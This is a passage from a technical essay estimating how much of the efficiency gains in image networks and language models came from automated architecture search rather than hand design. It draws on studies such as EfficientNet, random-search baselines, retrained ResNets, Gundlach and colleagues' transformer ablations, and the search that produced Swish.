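where ACC is accuracy, FLOPS is operations per image and T is a target of 400 million operations. A candidate that uses twice the target has its accuracy multiplied by 2^(−0.07), or 0.95. It therefore has to be about 5% more accurate in relative terms, for example 78.7% instead of 75%, to score as well as one on target.

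The winner was EfficientNet-B0. To make larger versions, Tan and Le multiplied its depth (number of layers), width (number of channels) and image resolution by fixed bases raised to one shared exponent φ:

depth = α^φ, width = β^φ, resolution = γ^φ, with α·β²·γ² ≈ 2

Width and resolution are squared because the number of operations in a convolution grows in proportion to depth but with the square of the other two. Each increase of φ by one therefore roughly doubles the operations. Tan and Le set φ to 1 and ran a small grid search around B0, which gave α = 1.2, β = 1.1 and γ = 1.15, so αβ²γ² is 1.92. With φ = 7, the formula gives images about 596 pixels wide and 96 times B0's operations. The largest model, B7, uses 600-pixel images and 95 times B0's operations.

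Tan and Le also applied the rule to hand-designed networks, which helps separate its effect from the searched baseline's. The table compares the rule's results with the best result from enlarging just one dimension. Operations per image, in billions, are in brackets.

| Network | Original accuracy | Best single dimension | Compound rule | Gain from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v1 | 70.6% (0.6) | 74.2% (2.2) | 75.6% (2.3) | 1.4 points |
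| MobileNet v2 | 72.0% (0.3) | 76.8% (1.2) | 77.4% (1.3) | 0.6 points |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% (4.1) | 78.1% (16.2) | 78.8% (16.7) | 0.7 points |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3% (0.4) | 79.1% (1.9) | 81.1% (1.8) | 2.0 points |

The rule helps every network, and B0 most, perhaps because Tan and Le fitted the rule's three bases to B0. B0 enlarged only in resolution takes 1.9 billion operations to reach 79.1% accuracy, while EfficientNet-B1, which is B0 enlarged by the rule, takes 0.70 billion. The rule therefore cuts the compute B0 needs at this accuracy by a factor of about 2.7.

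Most of EfficientNet's published advantage over ResNets came from sources other than search. ResNet-50 enlarged by EfficientNet's scaling rule needs 16.7 billion operations to reach 78.8% accuracy, about 24 times as many as EfficientNet-B1 uses to reach 79.1%. Search chose only the arrangement of the mobile building blocks, but the gap also includes the effects of the blocks themselves, squeeze-and-excitation and the training recipe.

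### Random and average networks from the same space

If people have filled a search space with good designs, even a crude search will find a good network. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested this using random search with early stopping. The search trains many random designs for one pass through the data, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times as long, and repeats. On CIFAR-10, random search reached an error of 2.85%, against 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method that saves compute by sharing weights among candidates. DARTS, which uses gradients to guide its search, still did better, but by less than earlier comparisons had suggested.

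Those earlier comparisons had included few random networks. The ENAS paper compared its method with one, and the DARTS paper used 24 on CIFAR-10 and eight on a language-modelling test. Li and Talwalkar tried more than 300 random networks on the language test, using about the same compute as DARTS. They also found that none of 12 recent search papers at major conferences supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

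Random search is still automated search, so Li and Talwalkar's result weakens the case for sophisticated search strategies but doesn't rule out a benefit from testing and selecting designs. A stricter comparison would use random designs without selecting among them.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, ran that comparison for eight search methods on five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they trained eight searched networks and eight networks drawn at random from the same space, using the same recipe, and computed

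relative improvement = 100 × (searched accuracy − random accuracy) / random accuracy

where both accuracies are averages. The largest improvement was 2.87%, and the worst result was a drop of 3.44%. Across their 40 published figures, the mean improvement works out at about 0.14%, and in 13 cases the searched networks did worse than the random ones.

Yang and colleagues trained 214 random networks from the DARTS search space on CIFAR-10. The average accuracy was 97.03%, the worst 96.18% and the best 97.56%. They then built a space with deliberately worse operations, and the average fell by only 0.18 percentage points. The number of cells, which people choose, had a much larger effect on accuracy than the operations inside them.

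The training recipe mattered even more. Eight random networks gained over three points on average with the most elaborate recipe compared with the simplest, while the largest improvement from any search method on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the best recipe, one of the eight reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the record at the time.

This evidence is a limited test of NASNet or EfficientNet. Yang and colleagues chose methods that took less than four GPU-days, a tiny fraction of what the original searches used, and most were variants of DARTS. The larger searches beat random search in their own comparisons. Zoph and colleagues' best network was over one point more accurate on CIFAR-10 than the best from random search, although both were scored after only 20 passes through the data. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is also so close to 100% that a small gap in accuracy can hide a real difference between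 networks. The best of the 214 random networks made 18% fewer errors than the average one, though some of that was luck. When Yang and colleagues retrained networks with a second random seed, accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average.

### Older networks with newer training

ResNet-50, a hand-designed network from 2015, was the usual baseline for searched networks, and researchers typically quoted its accuracy as about 76%. Wightman and colleagues raised this to 80.4% without changing the network. They trained it for 600 passes through the data instead of 90, and used stronger distortions of the training images, a different optimizer and a different loss function.

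They then trained other networks with the same recipe. EfficientNet-B2 also reached 80.4%, compared with a published 80.1%, and B0 reached 77.0%, compared with a published 77.1%. The EfficientNets gained little because their original recipe was already modern. Many earlier comparisons had compared a new network using new training methods with an old network using old ones.

With equal training, EfficientNet still used less compute. EfficientNet-B2 needs 1.0 billion operations per image, compared with 4.1 billion for ResNet-50. Both networks trained for the same number of passes, so training ResNet-50 took about 4.1 times as much compute.

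However, the same training recipe doesn't suit every network equally. Wightman and colleagues tuned theirs for ResNet-50, and with it EfficientNet-B4 reached 81.6%, below its published 82.9%. They also found that the choice of recipe changed whether ResNet-50 or DeiT-S, a transformer for images, scored higher. ResNet-50 led 79.9% to 79.6% under a recipe tuned for it, while DeiT-S led 80.4% to 79.2% under one tuned for DeiT-S.

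In *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), Bello, Fedus and colleagues trained ResNets with a recipe close to EfficientNet's. Their team included Zoph, who had led the NASNet search. The recipe alone raised a 200-layer ResNet's accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2%. Adding squeeze-and-excitation and making small changes to how the network shrinks the image raised it to 83.4%. Training accounts for 3.2 of the 4.4 points gained, or about three quarters.

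They also re-tested the compound scaling rule and found that the best way to enlarge a network depends on how long it trains. Extra width worked best with ten passes through the data, and extra depth worked best with 350. They concluded that a rule fitted to one small network could fail at larger sizes, and that EfficientNet's rule made images too large. When they increased resolution more slowly, the EfficientNets gave a better balance of speed and accuracy.

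### Hand design after EfficientNet

In *Designing Network Design Spaces*, Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020) combined human judgement with random sampling. They began with a simple type of residual network defined by 16 numbers, such as the width and depth of each stage, which allowed about 10¹⁸ possible networks. They trained 500 random samples for ten passes each over the training data and examined the distribution of errors. Then they restricted the space and sampled again. For example, forcing every stage to use the same group size for its convolutions did not worsen the distribution, and requiring later stages to be wider improved it substantially. In the final space, called RegNet, a simple linear formula with rounding sets the widths and depths.

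RegNet is a mixed case. People worked out the design rules, and the program varied only sizes within a fixed form, so it counts here as hand design plus tuning. Some of its findings contradict EfficientNet. The best RegNets did not use inverted bottlenecks, and they had about 20 blocks whatever their compute budget, whereas EfficientNet's compound scaling rule adds depth as networks grow.

Radosavovic and colleagues report that RegNets were more accurate than EfficientNets, and up to five times faster on GPUs, under comparable training and with similar operation counts. Bello and colleagues point out that these tests used short training with little regularization (measures that stop a network from memorising its training images), so the advantage might not hold under a modern training recipe. Wightman and colleagues' results partly test this for RegNetY-4GF and EfficientNet-B4, which both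 use about four billion operations. In published accuracy, EfficientNet-B4, the searched network, led by 3.5 points (82.9% to 79.4%). It still led under Wightman's longer, better training, but by only 0.1 points with the 600-pass recipe and 1.1 points with the 300-pass version.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, showed how far people could take a ResNet by borrowing ideas from transformers. A newer recipe alone raised ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 78.8%. They then changed the network one step at a time:

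- Redistributing blocks among the stages raised accuracy to 79.4%, and simplifying the first layer raised it to 79.5%.
- Filtering each channel separately, with more channels to compensate, brought it to 80.5%.
- Inverted bottlenecks brought it to 80.6%. Moving the filtering step earlier in each block cut the operations but cost 0.7 points, which filters of 7×7 instead of 3×3 then recovered.
- Removing most of the activation functions gave 81.3%, and removing some normalization layers gave 81.4%.

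By this point the network had passed Swin-T, a well-known image transformer that uses similar compute. The largest version of ConvNeXt, the finished design, reached 87.8%. The experiment is better evidence about accuracy than about compute, since EfficientNet-B4's published accuracy was 82.9% with a similar number of operations. It does show that people could still improve a seven-year-old design through careful ablation after the search boom.

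### Why fewer operations can take longer

In each comparison below, both networks used the same or closely matched training recipes. A speed advantage above 1x means the hand-designed network was faster.

| Hand-designed vs searched network | Accuracy | Operations (billions) | Searched network's saving in operations | Hand-designed network's speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 vs EfficientNet-B2 | 80.4% vs 80.4% | 4.1 vs 1.0 | 4.1x | 1.4x |
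| RegNetY-4GF vs EfficientNet-B3 | 81.5% vs 81.4% | 4.0 vs 1.8 | 2.2x | 1.6x |
| ResNet-RS-350 vs EfficientNet-B6 | 84.0% vs 84.0% | 69 vs 38 | 1.8x | 2.7x |

The first two rows come from Wightman and colleagues, who measured how fast the trained networks ran on a GPU. The third comes from Bello and colleagues, who measured the time per training step on Google's TPU chips. On a GPU, their ResNet's speed advantage was 3.3x. Every searched network was slower than its hand-designed counterpart, even though it needed fewer operations.

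A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and on modern processors the fetching is often the slower part. Speed therefore depends on how much arithmetic the chip does for each number it moves. An ordinary 3×3 convolution with 256 input channels performs 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 multiplications for each output value, while the version that filters each channel separately performs nine. That version avoids nearly all the arithmetic but still reads and writes large maps of the image, leaving much of the chip idle. Inverted bottlenecks make this worse by widening the representation just before this step. In the third comparison, the chips ran the ResNet at about five times as many operations per second as the EfficientNet (1.8 × 2.7).

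Memory use followed the same pattern. ResNet-RS-350 has 3.8 times as many parameters as EfficientNet-B6, but it needed only 7.3 gigabytes of memory during training, compared with 16.6 for EfficientNet-B6. Most of the memory holds intermediate results, which grow with image size, and EfficientNet-B6 uses images 528 pixels wide, compared with 256 for ResNet-RS-350.

Fewer operations did save time on other hardware. Tan and Le measured 0.098 seconds per image for EfficientNet-B1 on one CPU core, and 0.554 seconds for ResNet-152, a larger and less accurate network. Any share of algorithmic progress measured in FLOPs will therefore include a saving from EfficientNet that people training it on GPUs or TPUs did not get.

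### The case for the searched networks

EfficientNet is slow on such chips partly because Tan and Le's scoring formula penalised operations and ignored time, as they weren't designing for any particular device. Searches that measure time on the target device have done well on phones. MobileNetV3, which Google published in 2019, combined such a search with manual changes to its slowest layers. *MobileNetV4* (2024) reports 87% on ImageNet in 3.8 milliseconds per image on the AI chip of a Pixel 8 phone. On nearly all the phone hardware tested, no rival was both faster and more accurate than the MobileNetV4 family.

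Bello and colleagues beat EfficientNet with ResNets, but they still expected the best future networks to come from designing network and hardware together, especially for devices with limited resources, such as phones. Phone chips differ widely, and trying every combination of layer and size by hand on each one would be slow. But MobileNetV4 combines search with new building blocks designed by people and with distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a larger one, so the 87% figure reflects all three.

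The searched networks were also ahead when they appeared. EfficientNet came out in May 2019, ten months before RegNet and 22 months before the retrained ResNets of Bello's team. In the meantime, anyone who needed an efficient network could use EfficientNet but not these later rivals. By the counterfactual test, search brought the gain forward by one or two years. This estimate is generous to search, because most of the training methods and small design changes that improved the ResNets already existed in 2019, but nobody had combined them.

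Search also helped to cut training costs. AmoebaNet-D won a Stanford competition for the lowest cost of training on ImageNet, although Real and colleagues had extended the evolved design by hand and optimised it for speed. Three of EfficientNet-B0's seven main stages have 5×5 filters, at a time when 3×3 was standard. Liu and colleagues later found, in 2022, that larger filters improved their network too.

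The random-search results also have a favourable reading. Zoph and colleagues called the search space their main contribution and took the good performance of random search as a sign that they had constructed it well. That credit goes to people, however, since search spaces start from human designs, as Li and Talwalkar (2018) note in *What is neural architecture search?*

### What remains of the searched step

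With matched training, the searched networks still used 1.8x to 4.1x fewer operations than the hand-designed ones. Hand-designed building blocks could account for the whole difference. ResNets and RegNets don't filter each channel separately, and MobileNet v2, which does, already used 3.2x fewer operations than ResNet-50 without any search over its layout. These comparisons give only an upper bound on the value of the searched arrangement. A cleaner test would train average networks from EfficientNet's search space with EfficientNet's recipe. Yang and colleagues found almost no gain from search in tests of this kind, but they used other search spaces and searches that took much less compute.

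The ResNet-50 results allow a rough correction to the 15% share. ResNet-50 used 10.5 times as many operations as EfficientNet-B0 with the original recipes, and 4.1 times as many as EfficientNet-B2 at equal accuracy with a shared modern recipe. On a log scale, 60% of the advantage remained (log 4.1 / log 10.5). If the same fraction of the last step in the image record remained, that step would shrink from 1.8x to 1.4x, and its share of the 44-fold gain would fall from 15% to about 9%.

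The correction assumes that the recipe mattered as much over EfficientNet-b0's first four passes as it did over full training to a much higher accuracy, which nobody has measured. The correction may also be too large, because Wightman's team tuned the shared recipe for ResNet-50. But the 9% still includes squeeze-and-excitation and any other hand-designed advantage over ShuffleNet v2, the previous record holder. In the later comparisons with ResNets, the searched networks have no lead in training time on GPUs or TPUs.

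## Where the measured gains in language models came from

Published estimates of algorithmic progress in language models are far higher than the 44x in the image record. The usual starting point is Ho and colleagues' estimate of about 22,000x in roughly a decade. Like Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for image networks, it comes from fitting a formula to published results. Ho's team collected more than 400 language models and could use about 230. For each, they knew the publication date, number of parameters, amount of training data and loss on one of three standard text collections.

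Their formula starts from a scaling law, which predicts a model's loss L from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor that no model can get below. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too small a network and too little data. To capture progress, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective amounts that grow with the publication year Y:

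N_eff = N·e^(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

As in the image study, the fitted growth rates, here α′ and β′, measure the progress. Their sum is the growth rate of effective compute, because compute is roughly 6ND. The team tried around 90 versions of the formula and compared how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

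They call the 22,000x figure a naive extrapolation of that trend. They date it to 2014–2023, although later papers often quote it for 2012–2023. No pair of models in their data shows a gain that large. Compounded over nine years, the confidence interval runs from about 190x to 17 million x. In a 2026 review based on updated data, Epoch AI gives a central estimate of 3x per year, with an even wider interval of 1.5x to 64x.

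The formula can't separate better algorithms from better data, since both lower the loss for a given N and D. It also has no terms for individual inventions, except in one variant that includes a term for the transformer. That variant gave the estimates of a 7x gain and 20% share mentioned earlier.

### Do better laboratories use more data?

Ho's formula treats all laboratories publishing at the same time as equally good at designing algorithms. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this could bias the result in either direction, because laboratories choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their algorithms are.

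Whitfill simplifies the formula to its data term, so the rate of progress is the yearly fall in loss divided by β, which measures how quickly loss falls as data grows. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, the estimate of β includes part of the algorithms' effect, so it is too high and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If those laboratories use less data because their algorithms need less, the errors are reversed. In simulations with a true rate of 45% per year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and algorithm quality gave an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 gave 93%.

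Some evidence suggests that the estimate is too high. β is around 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, but around 0.04 in Ho's fit. Whitfill says that, on a first pass, this difference would mean the rate of progress is overstated by a factor of about nine, but warns that the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

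Because the growth is exponential, correcting a ninefold overestimate of the rate means taking the ninth root of the total, which would reduce 22,000x to about 3x. That is hard to believe, since experiments on tiny models have already found more than 3x. But even halving the rate would cut the total to about 150x. To address this problem, Whitfill proposes experiments in which researchers set the compute and the algorithm themselves.

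### What the newer parts do and what each is worth

Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped one part at a time for an alternative, adjusted the learning rate, and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose that target because it was the lowest loss that every version could reach.

Switching from gradient descent with momentum to the AdamW optimizer gave a 1.67x gain, which stayed about the same as the models grew. AdamW is a version of Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v). Adam changes the weight by η·m/√v, where η is the learning rate, so weights with small gradients still move a useful distance. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, though this made almost no difference in the experiment. The experiment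 did not cover later optimizers such as Lion, which came from automated search, or Muon.

Moving the normalization step gave the largest gain, 1.87x. Each layer F of a transformer adds its output to its input x. The original design normalized the sum, norm(x + F(x)), while newer designs normalize only the input to F, x + F(norm(x)). The newer designs change x only by addition as it passes through the network, so gradients can reach the early layers without being rescaled at every step. RMSNorm, a simpler normalization that doesn't subtract the mean, added another 1.09x.

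Gundlach's team measured a 1.44x gain from rotary position encoding. Attention, the transformer's central operation, compares tokens with one another but has no built-in information about their order. The original transformer added a pattern of sine waves to each token to mark its position. Rotary encoding instead rotates the numbers that represent a token by an angle proportional to its position, so a comparison between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Other measurements range from 1.1x to 1.7x. The gain probably depends on the length of the text, and Gundlach's team used sequences of only 128 tokens.

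The remaining changes produced smaller gains. SwiGLU, a newer activation function, gave 1.17x, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

Multiplying the separate gains from the four parts that changed after 2017 (normalization, positional encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule) gives a predicted total gain of 3.55x. To test this prediction, Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with the older version of all four parts. They measured a gain of 1.33x for the modern transformer over the retro one, which is less than a quarter of the predicted gain on a logarithmic scale.

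The size of the shortfall depends on how the gain is measured. Fitting curves to models of many sizes gives 1.33x, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7x, or 78% of the prediction on a log scale. Both methods show that the parts overlap, but 1.33x is at the low end of what the experiments support.

### The transformer's growing lead

An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. Attention gives each token direct access to all the earlier ones. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of those tokens' values. When the network processes a pronoun, it can therefore use a name from hundreds of words earlier without having to keep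 that name in a fixed-size memory.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, stress a second advantage of transformers, which can process all the tokens of a training text at once. An LSTM needs n sequential steps for a text of n tokens. Parallel processing shortens training time but doesn't reduce FLOPs, and the computation needed for attention grows as n². *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), drawing on earlier scaling experiments, attributes the transformer's better scaling to its use of long contexts.

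To see how the lead changes with compute, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. They took 1.9 as the floor for the loss and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute C:

- LSTM: loss above the floor = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)
- Retro transformer: loss above the floor = 74.9 · C^(−0.089)
- Modern transformer: loss above the floor = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

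The two transformer curves are nearly parallel, so the changes made after 2017 give about the same gain at every scale tested. The LSTM curve is much flatter. At a loss 3.4 above the floor, the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9x, and at 2.5 above the floor it was 29x. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies this gain by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4.

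Extending the curves gives a gain of about 77x at 2017 compute levels. For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3 × 10²² operations, based on the trend in notable models. At that scale, the gain from the LSTM to a retro transformer is 352x, when the transformer is trained with the split of compute between parameters and data that was standard in 2020.

Other estimates of the transformer's gain vary widely:

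| Source | Evidence | Gain from the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Formula fitted to published models | 7.2x (3.3x to 45.7x) |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Published translation results | 20x to 50x |
| Hernandez and Brown | Translation from English to French | 61x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Scaling curves extended to 2017 compute | 77x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Scaling curves extended to 2023 compute | 352x |

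The 61x figure is relative to a translation model from 2014, while Sanderson and colleagues compare the transformer with the best rivals of its own time. The 50x figure is based on an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined, which makes the older method look especially compute-intensive.

The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 50, and different amounts of compute don't explain the gap, since Ho's estimate is still only 6.6x at 10²² operations. In Ho's formula, switching to a transformer lowers the loss by 4.6% at every scale. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, another term in the fit must absorb that growth. This is most likely the calendar-year term, because training budgets rose each year. Part of the 22,000x that looks like a steady stream of inventions would then come from the transformer, a single 2017 invention whose benefit grew with scale.

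Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline matters with a series of modern transformers that get bigger each year but don't otherwise change. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against a smaller transformer of the same design.

### Chinchilla and the division of compute

With a fixed amount of compute, developers can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27, where C is training compute. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally. Their rule is named after Chinchilla, the model they trained to demonstrate it. Later work traced Kaplan's error to several causes, including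 the use of small models and a parameter count that left some parameters out.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction rather than measuring it. They assumed Hoffmann's formula for the loss was correct, used it to calculate the loss that Kaplan's rule would produce at each budget, and then found the smaller budget that would reach the same loss under the new rule. For 1.3 × 10²² operations, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while Hoffmann's formula gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. The gain is 3.7x at that budget but only about 1.2x at 10²⁰ operations, which helps explain why nobody noticed the mistake sooner. Ho and colleagues had made a similar calculation and found gains of 2x to 4x for the largest models of the time.

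The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did. People ran the experiments behind both rules and chose the form of each, so the correction counts as hand-designed, although they used tuning to fit its numbers.

### The total and its weak points

Putting these together gives a total gain of about 3,360x over an LSTM at 2023 compute:

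| Step | Gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6x | 12% |

"Everything else" is mostly mixture of experts, a design in which a small router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, so that a model can have far more parameters than it uses for any one token. Gundlach's team did not test it but took a gain of 2x from the literature, which leaves about 1.3x for the changes in the retro transformer experiment. All three of their scaled-up model families used a form of Adam, so the table has no separate gain for the optimizer.

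The 3,360x figure is extrapolated from very small experiments. The largest models used about 10¹⁷ operations, so the extrapolation covers a factor of roughly 100,000. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. Epoch AI criticized an earlier version of the paper for the same reason, and added that the dependence on scale could itself change at larger scales.

Because the curves extend so far, a small change in slope can greatly change the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, and the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. In a harsher test that also changed the predicted losses within the range they had measured, it ranged from 17x to 2,160,000x.

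The shares vary less than the total. If the 2.6x and 3.7x are right and only the transformer's gain changes, "everything else" is 15% of the logarithm of the total gain when the total is 485x and 9% when it is 35,860x.

Better tuning could also change the LSTM's curve, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published little on scaling LSTMs. But sequences of 128 tokens probably understate the transformer's advantage, since it makes better use of long texts. Using an LSTM from before 2017 as the baseline favors the transformer, though. Without the transformer, people would hardly have trained the same LSTM at 2023 scale instead of looking for something better, and Gundlach's team left out later variants such as xLSTM. A stronger baseline would reduce the transformer's lead but wouldn't by itself raise the share from automated search, since the known alternatives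 are also designed by hand.

The 2x estimate for mixture of experts may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, with estimates of 7x at 10²² operations in one and 20x at 10²⁰ in the other. A 7x gain would raise the total to about 11,800x, and mixture of experts would account for 21% of it on a log scale.

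### Data or algorithms?

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same collection of web text, so their experiments can't measure the contribution of better data. They estimate from the literature that most older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although the creators of DCLM, a newer dataset, claim a 10x gain. They acknowledge that more recent datasets could matter more, and cite an experiment that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published in September 2026.

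Patel and Han took one public model recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest dataset is OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, and the latest is UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier filtered from a much larger web crawl. They trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset with compute budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, and kept the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the context length the same. Loss on a fixed text would have favoured models trained on similar text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

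At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data gave a gain of 12.0x and the newer recipes 3.7x. Together, the newest recipe and data improved efficiency by 1.57x per year, which compounds to about 15x over six years. The two gains evidently didn't multiply. If they had, the total would have been 44x, with data accounting for about 66% of it on a log scale. Patel and Han found little interaction between recipes and data in the test scores, but additive effects on scores don't guarantee that compute gains multiply.

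This result is consistent with Gundlach's. Patel and Han started in 2019, with the transformer already in place, and let each combination use its own best balance of parameters and data, which excludes the two largest items in Gundlach's total. For the remaining items, the experiments give roughly the same result, that changes to the transformer itself have been worth only a few times the compute at small scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay that relies heavily on an earlier version of Gundlach's paper, likewise guesses that the gain since 2018 has been less than 10x.

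The gain from better data may shrink in larger models. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit most from careful selection because they have little capacity to spare, while large ones can tolerate poorer text. Two studies of data filtering are consistent with this. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) finds that the best filter becomes looser as compute, C, grows. For one pool of text, the best fraction to keep rises as C^0.25 and should reach about 30% at 10²³ operations. For another, it rises as C^0.14 and should reach about 10% at the same compute. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) concludes that, with enough compute and limited data, it is best not to filter at all.

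Recipe gains may be understated because much work on architecture went into keeping very large training runs stable and affordable, an effect that barely shows up in small experiments. Patel and Han also had to extrapolate some of their gains, tuned mainly the learning rate, and chose one recipe and one dataset to represent each year. Tests of programming or mathematics could have given a different split.

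The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the broader argument for data, and Epoch AI considers his case the best available. Developers have moved from largely uncurated web pages to heavily processed text, much of it synthetic (written by other models) and aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. They also spend billions of dollars on data. Millidge adds that Qwen3 (2025) is far better than Llama 2 (2023), although their architectures are very similar.

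Training on another model's output can produce especially large reductions in training compute. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its larger teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. The 3% figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so it overstates the reduction.

Epoch AI concludes that better data and scale-dependent algorithms were both important, but is not sure that either or both can explain the measured rates. Its best guess for recent progress, including later stages of training, is about 10x per year. At that rate, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a millionfold gain, even though the two models have broadly similar architectures. Capabilities also kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms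 do.

Fogelson, one of Gundlach's co-authors, has rejected attributing the 6.5x gap between Gundlach's 3,360x and Ho's 22,000x to data, saying that the paper does not claim data must fill it. The two totals may also cover different periods. At the 2.83x per year that Gundlach's team quotes from Ho, reaching 22,000x takes 9.6 years, while reaching 3,360x at the team's own rate of 2.1x per year takes about 11. Eleven years at Ho's rate would give around 90,000x and a gap closer to 28x.

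### How much is left for a searched part

People designed the transformer, corrected Kaplan's scaling rule and developed mixture of experts. On a log scale, these three advances account for about 97% of the 3,360x gain at 2023 compute. The other 3% is a 1.3x gain from newer normalization, position encodings, activation functions and schedules, most of which people also designed. Among the components Gundlach's team tested, any found by automated search can therefore have contributed at most about 3% of the total.

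The limit is higher at small scale, where the transformer's lead is smaller. Multiplying the 7.9x for all the tested changes since the LSTM by 2x for mixture of experts gives a total of 15.8x at that scale. The logarithm of the 1.33x from the newer parts is about 10% of the logarithm of that total.

Automated search could also have contributed to the progress that these experiments don't explain. If it produced the entire 6.5x gap as well as the 1.3x, its share of Ho's 22,000x would be log 8.5 / log 22,000, or about 21%. This assumes that both totals are accurate and that better data, tokenizers and other hand-designed improvements contributed nothing to the gap.

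## Searched parts inside language models

Of the newer transformer parts that Gundlach and colleagues tested, only SwiGLU came partly from automated search. It combines Swish, an activation function that a Google team found by search in 2017, with a gate that people designed. Later searches at Google for larger changes to the transformer produced the Evolved Transformer in 2019 and Primer in 2021.

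### The search for Swish

Activation functions are convenient to search over, because one can replace another without any other change to the network. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, built their candidates from small units of the form

b(u₁(x), u₂(x))

where x is the weighted sum inside a neuron, u₁ and u₂ each transform one number, and b combines the two results. Their menu had 25 choices for u, such as −x, x² and sin(x), and 10 choices for b, such as addition and taking the larger value. The full menu gives 25 × 25 × 10 = 6,250 combinations for a single unit, few enough for a program to try them all. Chaining several units gives around 10¹² possibilities, so for those the team used a controller trained by reinforcement learning, as in the NASNet search.

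The program trained each candidate in a small residual network on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps and scored its accuracy. Complicated formulas did worse than simple ones, and the best needed only one or two units. Ramachandran and colleagues then tried eight of the best new functions in three larger networks. Two of them matched or beat ReLU every time, and the team chose this one:

Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(βx), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

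The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so Swish suppresses large negative inputs and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The number β can be fixed or learned during training. Swish is the straight line x/2 when β is zero and approaches ReLU as β grows.

One of the ten choices for b was sigmoid(x₁)·x₂, which gives Swish directly when its inputs are βx and x. People had therefore already supplied the main idea, and the program's contribution was to pick it out from thousands of alternatives.

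The team highlighted ImageNet gains of 0.9 percentage points for a phone-sized NASNet and 0.6 for Inception-ResNet-v2, a large hand-designed network. Their detailed results also include other hand-designed activation functions. The table shows top-1 accuracy, using the median of three runs for the first two networks.

| Network | ReLU | Swish, β learned | Swish, β = 1 | Best other hand-designed function |
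|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile NASNet-A | 73.6% | 74.9% | 74.7% | 74.7% (PReLU) |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 79.6% | 80.2% | 80.3% | 80.2% (Softplus) |
| MobileNet | 72.0% | 74.2% | 74.2% | 74.2% (PReLU) |
| Inception-v3 | 78.4% | 78.7% | 78.7% | 78.7% (Softplus) |
| Inception-v4 | 79.2% | 79.3% | 79.3% | 79.6% (Softplus) |

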